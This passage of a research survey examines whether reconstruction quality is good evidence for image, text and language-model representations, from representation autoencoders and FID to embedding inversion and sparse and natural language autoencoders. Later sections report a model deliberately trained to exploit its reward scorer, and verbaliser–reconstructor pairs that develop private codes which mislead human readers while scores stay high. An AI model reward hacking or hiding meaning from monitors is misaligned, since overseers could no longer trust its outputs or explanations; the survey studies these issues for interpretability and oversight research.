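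A representation autoencoder (RAE) goes further and doesn't train the encoder at all. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, froze several vision encoders and trained a transformer decoder on each, using absolute pixel error, LPIPS and an adversarial loss. Researchers had widely assumed that such encoders keep the content of an image and lose the detail needed to rebuild it. The decoders nevertheless reached a better rFID than the SD-VAE:

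| Encoder | rFID | Linear probe on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| SigLIP2, trained with captions | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |

The MAE gave by far the best reconstructions, but DINOv2 gave the best generated images, so people who chose the encoder by reconstruction quality, as is usual, would again have chosen the wrong one.

An RAE does not compress the picture in the usual sense, because DINOv2 outputs 256 vectors of 768 numbers, exactly as many numbers as the picture has pixel values. The RAE's pixel accuracy is also worse than its good rFID suggests, as the figures from *DecQ* showed.

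Diffusion transformers trained on the embeddings performed poorly at first. A standard one reached a gFID of 23.08, compared with 7.13 on the SD-VAE's embeddings, and a small one failed completely, at 215.76. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues trained diffusion models on a single image, which any adequate model should be able to memorise. Models narrower than the embedding could not memorise it, however many layers they had.

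The reason is that diffusion training adds noise along every coordinate, and the network has to predict this noise even where the clean embeddings hardly vary. A network that passes everything through $d$ channels can't keep track of noise in $n$ coordinates if $d$ is smaller than $n$. For a single image, Zheng and colleagues prove that its loss cannot fall below

$$\frac{n-d}{n}$$

With 384 channels and embeddings of 768 coordinates, the limit is 0.5, and the measured loss was 0.52. With 768 channels and 1,024 coordinates, the limit is 0.25 and the loss was 0.27.

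Zheng and colleagues therefore widened the generator, partly by adding a shallow but wide final section. They also adjusted the noise levels to the length of the embeddings and trained the decoder on slightly noisy embeddings so it could tolerate the generator's errors. The gFID fell to 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it. The embeddings came from the same frozen encoder throughout, so the problems that had seemed to come from long embeddings were partly caused by using generators designed for short ones.

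### Adding up the layers

RAEv2, which Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, recovers much of the missing pixel detail without training the encoder. Instead of using only the last layer, it adds up the outputs of the last $K$ layers:

$$z = \sum_{\ell=L-K+1}^{L} z_\ell$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) describes the purpose as balancing the fine spatial structure in earlier layers with the more abstract content in deeper ones. The embedding stays the same length.

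With DINOv3 as the encoder, using 23 layers instead of one raised the PSNR from 18.93 to 27.03, which means the squared error fell by a factor of about 6.5. The rFID improved from 0.60 to 0.18, but linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 85.4% to 85.2%.

Without guidance, the extra detail made generation worse, with gFID doubling from its best value of 1.50 near $K=1$ to 3.01 at $K=23$. With guidance, a moderate amount of extra detail improved the images. The gFID was best at $K=7$, at 1.06, and rose to 1.25 at $K=23$. Reconstruction and generation therefore still conflict somewhat, but far less than among the 13 autoencoders.

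Detail matters more when a model has to continue a real scene, because an invented detail that would be harmless in a single picture can contradict earlier frames. Singh and colleagues trained generators to predict what a moving robot's camera would record over the next 16 seconds. With the original RAE, objects flickered, and the number of windows on a building could change from one frame to the next. RAEv2 reduced the Fréchet video distance, a version of FID for video, from 312 to 106. Singh and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the earlier layers, which keep the texture and geometry needed for consistency between frames.

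They also looked for properties of an encoder that predict generation quality. Across 27 vision encoders used as plain RAEs, those with higher linear-probe accuracy tended to give a better gFID, with a correlation of magnitude 0.81. But accuracy is not a precise guide, since WebSSL and DINOv2 both scored about 84% and had gFIDs of 8.60 and 3.75, respectively.

### CT scans and chest X-rays

Nearly all of these results come from ImageNet. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison on medical images. The researchers varied the compression and the form of the code within a single autoencoder design, then trained a diffusion model on each version under the same protocol. This gave 27 systems for 3D CT scans of the lungs and 24 for chest X-rays.

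For CT, the autoencoder with the smallest reconstruction error ranked 22nd of 27 by the FID of its generated scans, and the one with the best FID ranked 25th for reconstruction. The mismatch was much smaller for X-rays, where the best autoencoder for reconstruction ranked third of 24 by FID. In both cases, the best reconstructions came from the weakest compression (a factor of 4 along each side) and the best FID came from the strongest (a factor of 16).

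The extra dimension may partly explain the difference. Going from a factor of 16 to a factor of 4 gives the generator 16 times as many positions to model in a flat image and 64 times as many in a volume. There were also only 800 CT scans to learn from, compared with 10,000 X-rays.

The result also depended on the generator. Seyfarth and colleagues took the best-reconstructing autoencoder at each of three compression factors and replaced the original diffusion network with a transformer. The best FID for both kinds of image then came from a compression factor of 8, rather than 16 as with the original network. They trained each system only once, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

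### How far to trust FID

For X-rays, Seyfarth and colleagues computed FID twice, once with features from a network trained on medical images and once with features from the usual Inception network. The two rankings of the 24 systems had a correlation of only 0.45. The system with the best reconstructions had a better Inception FID than the system with the best medical FID. The researchers also damaged sets of real images in known ways, for example by blurring the images or removing some types of case, and found no measure that detected every kind of damage.

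Small differences in FID mean little even on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues scored the same generator at 3.37 under one common procedure and 3.47 under another, which used different reference statistics and a different implementation of Inception. The guided gFIDs of RAE and RAEv2, 1.13 and 1.06, differ by less than that. Singh and colleagues say practitioners may learn little from such gains. They also report Fréchet distances in six feature spaces. RAEv2 was best in five, and REPA-E, a rival method, was best in the sixth, which used MAE features. On a test of how well images match their prompts, RAEv2 scored 62.4 and FLUX-VAE 41.7 after initial training. The gap narrowed after further training on selected examples, when the scores were 82.7 and 78.3.

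A model can also improve its FID by copying training images. Seyfarth and colleagues counted the generated CT scans that were more similar to a training scan than almost any other patient's scan was. The system with the best reconstructions produced 374 such scans out of 800, and the system with the best FID produced 625. For X-rays, the counts were 369 and 672 out of 5,000. Systems with heavier compression generally produced more of these matches, so some of their advantage in FID may come from copying. In medicine, this could expose patients' records.

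## Is reconstruction good evidence for embeddings of text and language-model activations?

Search systems often store each passage of text as an embedding. Their encoders learn to place passages with similar meanings close together, so a search can return the passages whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. This training doesn't require an embedding to preserve exact wording, and companies have often treated stored embeddings as private because they assumed nobody could turn them back into text. A text decoder has to choose specific words and can't average several possible originals as an image decoder can, so its errors tend to be fluent but wrong sentences instead of blur.

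### Rebuilding a passage from one vector

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested the privacy assumption with a method called Vec2Text:

1. A network guesses the text from its embedding $e$.
2. The original encoder embeds the guess, which gives a second embedding $\hat e$.
3. Another network receives $e$, $\hat e$, their difference and the guess, and writes a corrected text.
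4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 50 times.

They tried it on Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), each encoded by GTR-base as 768 numbers. The first guess was never exactly right. After 50 corrections, 41% of the passages were exactly right, and following several candidate texts at once raised this to 92%. The embeddings were the same throughout, so the first reconstruction was a poor measure of what they contained, as in Iyatomi's experiment with images.

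The embedding had enough room to encode the words. Specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 takes at most 480 bits, less than one bit for each number in the embedding.

Longer passages are harder to recover. From an OpenAI encoder's embeddings, Morris and colleagues recovered 61% of 32-token passages but only 8% of passages of about 81 tokens. Some of that drop may come from the decoder. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, but for this encoder they had only the decoder trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. It recovered 5% of the 32-token passages, compared with 61% for the decoder trained for that length. With GTR-base, they confirmed the original result, recovering 94%.

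Newer commercial embeddings are also vulnerable to this attack. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones. These rates probably understate what the embeddings contain, because the tests allowed only five corrections and followed a single candidate. The health-related texts may have been easier because many use stock phrases that a decoder can guess, such as "What are the symptoms of". Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, recover the main content of a text without training a decoder for each encoder.

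### Exact wording and meaning

An exact reconstruction shows that the embedding contains the wording, but not that it organises texts by meaning. Seputis and colleagues recovered 36% of a set of easy passwords, which look like "josue12", and 4% of hard ones. These strings have little meaning, so recovering them mainly shows that the embedding records spelling.

An embedding can also remain useful when reconstruction fails. Morris and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in GTR-base embeddings. These vectors have length 1, so the noise has a length of about $0.01\sqrt{768} = 0.28$, and the cosine between the clean and noisy versions is about 0.96. Search quality fell by 2%, while the reconstructions' BLEU score, which measures how well their short word sequences match the original text, fell by 87%.

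Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern when they rounded each number in the embeddings to 8 bits. On a collection of arguments, BLEU dropped from 59.1 to 19.0 while the search score stayed at 0.281. They explain that rounding destroys the fine differences that identify exact words but keeps the coarse ones that search depends on. But they used decoders trained on unrounded embeddings, and a decoder trained on rounded ones might recover much more of the text.

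### Compressed text and the next word

Language models need more computing time for longer inputs, so researchers try to represent long passages with fewer vectors. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) renders the text as an image and encodes the image. It attracted attention because its decoder could rebuild long passages from about one vector for every ten text tokens.

Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding*, asked whether such vectors also help a model predict what comes next. They compressed 1,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in three ways: with DeepSeek-OCR's image encoder, by averaging each run of ten token vectors, and with a small convolutional network called the hierarchical encoder. All three used the same decoder design. For comparison, a truncation baseline kept only the last 115 tokens.

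The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicts every token with certainty. The last column gives the average log-probability of correct answers to questions about facts in the passage. Values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Vectors | Perplexity, rebuilding the text | Perplexity, next 1,000 tokens | Answers to questions |
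|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 116 | 1.06 | 5.18 | −2.23 |
| Averaging | 102 | 1.16 | 5.19 | −2.56 |
| Hierarchical encoder | 127 | 1.00 | 5.05 | −2.08 |
| Truncation | 116 | – | 5.13 | −2.95 |
| Full text | 1,001 | – | 4.80 | −1.07 |

The image encoder allowed almost perfect reconstruction but predicted the continuation slightly worse than truncation did. Further training on reconstruction didn't help. An encoder that Lee and colleagues first trained to rebuild Wikipedia text reached 5.21, compared with 5.18 for one that started from DeepSeek-OCR's published weights.

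Missing information cannot easily explain this. A decoder could rebuild nearly the whole passage from the hierarchical encoder's vectors, and a model that first wrote out the passage could then predict the continuation from the full text. But the decoder had to predict the continuation directly from the vectors, and less of the information was usable for that.

Truncation did worst on the questions because it had discarded most of the facts. Predicting the next words well depends heavily on the most recent text, while the questions covered the whole passage, so neither test alone is enough to judge how useful the vectors are. Lee and colleagues ran each configuration once and only on 1,000-token passages. Compression might have a larger advantage over truncation on longer passages.

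*When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in models that reason before answering. These models can read text from an image, but they reason for longer, which can cancel the saving from compression. Their reasoning returned to normal when they worked from their own transcription, so the words were available in the image but harder to use in that form.

The averaging method also shows how much of a text a decoder can supply. The average of ten token vectors doesn't depend on their order. Ten different tokens have about 3.6 million possible orders, and choosing among them takes 15.1 nats. A perplexity of 1.16 corresponds to a total loss of 1.5 nats for ten tokens, so the decoder must have worked out most of the order from its knowledge of English.

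Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much DeepSeek-OCR depends on such knowledge by corrupting words and sentences so that they no longer made sense. Its accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%. Traditional text-recognition software was affected much less, so the images were probably still legible.

### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

Inside a language model, each layer produces a vector for every token, called an activation. Researchers would like to know which concepts these vectors represent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to split an activation $h$ into a small number of features:

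$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e) \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a direction that belongs to one feature, and $f$ contains the features' strengths. There are usually many more features than numbers in $h$, so the SAE could copy its input if it used them freely. A typical training loss therefore penalises their total strength:

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

This pushes most strengths to zero. Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that the loss would be just as low if nobody could interpret the features. People or other models name each feature afterwards by looking for what the inputs that activate it have in common.

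Two scores measure how well an SAE reconstructs. The first is the fraction of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always returning the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The second is the share of the model's loss recovered. Researchers put $\hat h$ in place of $h$, let the model continue, and compare its prediction loss $L_{\hat h}$ with its normal loss $L_h$ and with its loss $L_0$ when zeros replace the activation:

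$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\hat h}}{L_0 - L_h}$$

Both scores can be high despite important errors. Suppose the total variance is 1 and a feature for deception adds a vector of squared length 0.1 to one activation in 1,000. If the feature is unrelated to everything else, leaving it out lowers the explained variance by only about 0.0001. The second score is high partly because replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much. If the losses are 3.0 normally, 3.3 with the SAE and 12 with zeros, the SAE recovers 97% of the loss, but the model's perplexity has risen by 35%.

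An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still have the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and its activation for a dog is their sum. An SAE with these two features reconstructs the activation exactly with a penalty of $2\lambda$, while an SAE with one combined feature for dogs does so with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the second SAE, whose "animal" feature stays off for dogs. *SAEBench* (2025) measures this fault, called feature absorption, along with how well SAEs work for practical uses such as making a model unlearn a subject.

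### Random features as a control

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. When reconstructions replaced the original activations, the frozen versions disturbed the model's predictions only modestly more than trained SAEs did. A version that could slightly adjust its random decoder came close to trained standard ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. In tests of how well five features could predict a property of the text, the frozen versions trailed trained SAEs by 3–8%.

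A good reconstruction score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses, because features close to random can score nearly as well. But this doesn't show that trained features are meaningless. Small adjustments to thousands of directions can add up to a lot of learning, and a random direction can help with prediction without matching any single concept.

The best defence of such features comes from changing them and observing how the model's answer changes. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Using a relative of the SAE that imitates the model's computation, they found that a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". If these labels had been wrong, the answer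 would probably not have changed to "Sacramento", however good the reconstruction was. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls SAEs a valuable tool.

### Describing an activation in words

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, takes an activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to reduce the squared error of the prediction, the verbaliser by reinforcement learning that gives higher rewards for better reconstructions.

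This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries written by Claude, which gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalise the verbaliser for departing too far from that style. Further training raises the explained variance to 0.6 to 0.8, but the descriptions still contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and their rate stays roughly flat during training.

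### How a false description can score well

The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that separates truth from reconstruction. It trained two NLAs on the model Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's best guesses about what the model might represent, and the other from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude then judged whether the claims in the NLAs' own descriptions fitted the text:

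| Starting descriptions | Explained variance, before and after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with nearly equal scores, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. The first NLA's descriptions became less plausible as its score improved.

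A few true details may be enough for a high score. If the topic and the last word account for 70% of the variance, a description that gets both right can reach 0.70 even if everything else in it is wrong, provided the reconstructor ignores the errors. Claude's false descriptions still usually quoted the last word correctly. A third NLA, trained only on the part of the description about the end of the text, reached 0.67.

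*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested a published NLA for the same model by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got clearly worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But paraphrasing had little effect on reconstruction, while hiding the content words made it much worse, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the general subject.

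False statements can also work as a private code. Suppose the verbaliser always writes "Ohio" for Texas and "Texas" for Ohio, and the reconstructor swaps them back. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general result. If $\pi$ is any reversible relabelling of descriptions $z$, and $R$ is the reconstructor, then

$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big) = R(z)$$

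so every reconstruction score stays the same, while a human reader is misled.

Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial stories and sales listings, where he knew the true content of every activation. The reconstructions depended on false wording, but most of this dependence disappeared when he switched to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser. The dependence on true claims remained. Codes seem less important in full-sized NLAs. Explained variance fell only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French.

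Denamganaï also tested what readers, including language models, can learn from the descriptions by having them pick the true account of a conversation from several candidates. On his scale, 0% is performance with shuffled descriptions and 100% is a perfect ranking. When the false accounts came from other conversations, readers of the Qwen descriptions scored 58–74%. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims, a language model scored 12% using the Qwen descriptions and about 25% using those for another model, Gemma. That reader scored 92–100% when given the conversation itself.

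Šekrst and Geld also distinguish identifying from explaining. A passport number identifies a person without describing them, and a description can likewise single out an activation without explaining what it does in the model.

### The case for the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge these limits and advise people to read the descriptions for themes rather than individual claims. They found that themes were right more often than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

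They also used the descriptions to change what a model did. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed the activation from both versions, and added the difference between the reconstructions to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme to match.

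In a practical test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could find this cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help the agents, with or without that data.

These results support using NLAs to suggest hypotheses, but a successful intervention doesn't confirm every word of a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made test prompts more realistic and found that the descriptions less often mentioned being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that activations encoding only how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same result, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

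In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested how the usefulness of NLA descriptions changes during training. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to guess the native language of an essay's writer. It usually did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay, so the descriptions contained information that the model could not otherwise report. Across 12 training runs, scores on all the tests rose during the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less helpful for dating books and for revealing how the model solved mathematics problems.

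They suggest that details that help more with reconstruction can displace details useful to an investigator. As a partial remedy, they rewarded true claims and penalized false ones during a final 50 training steps. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.
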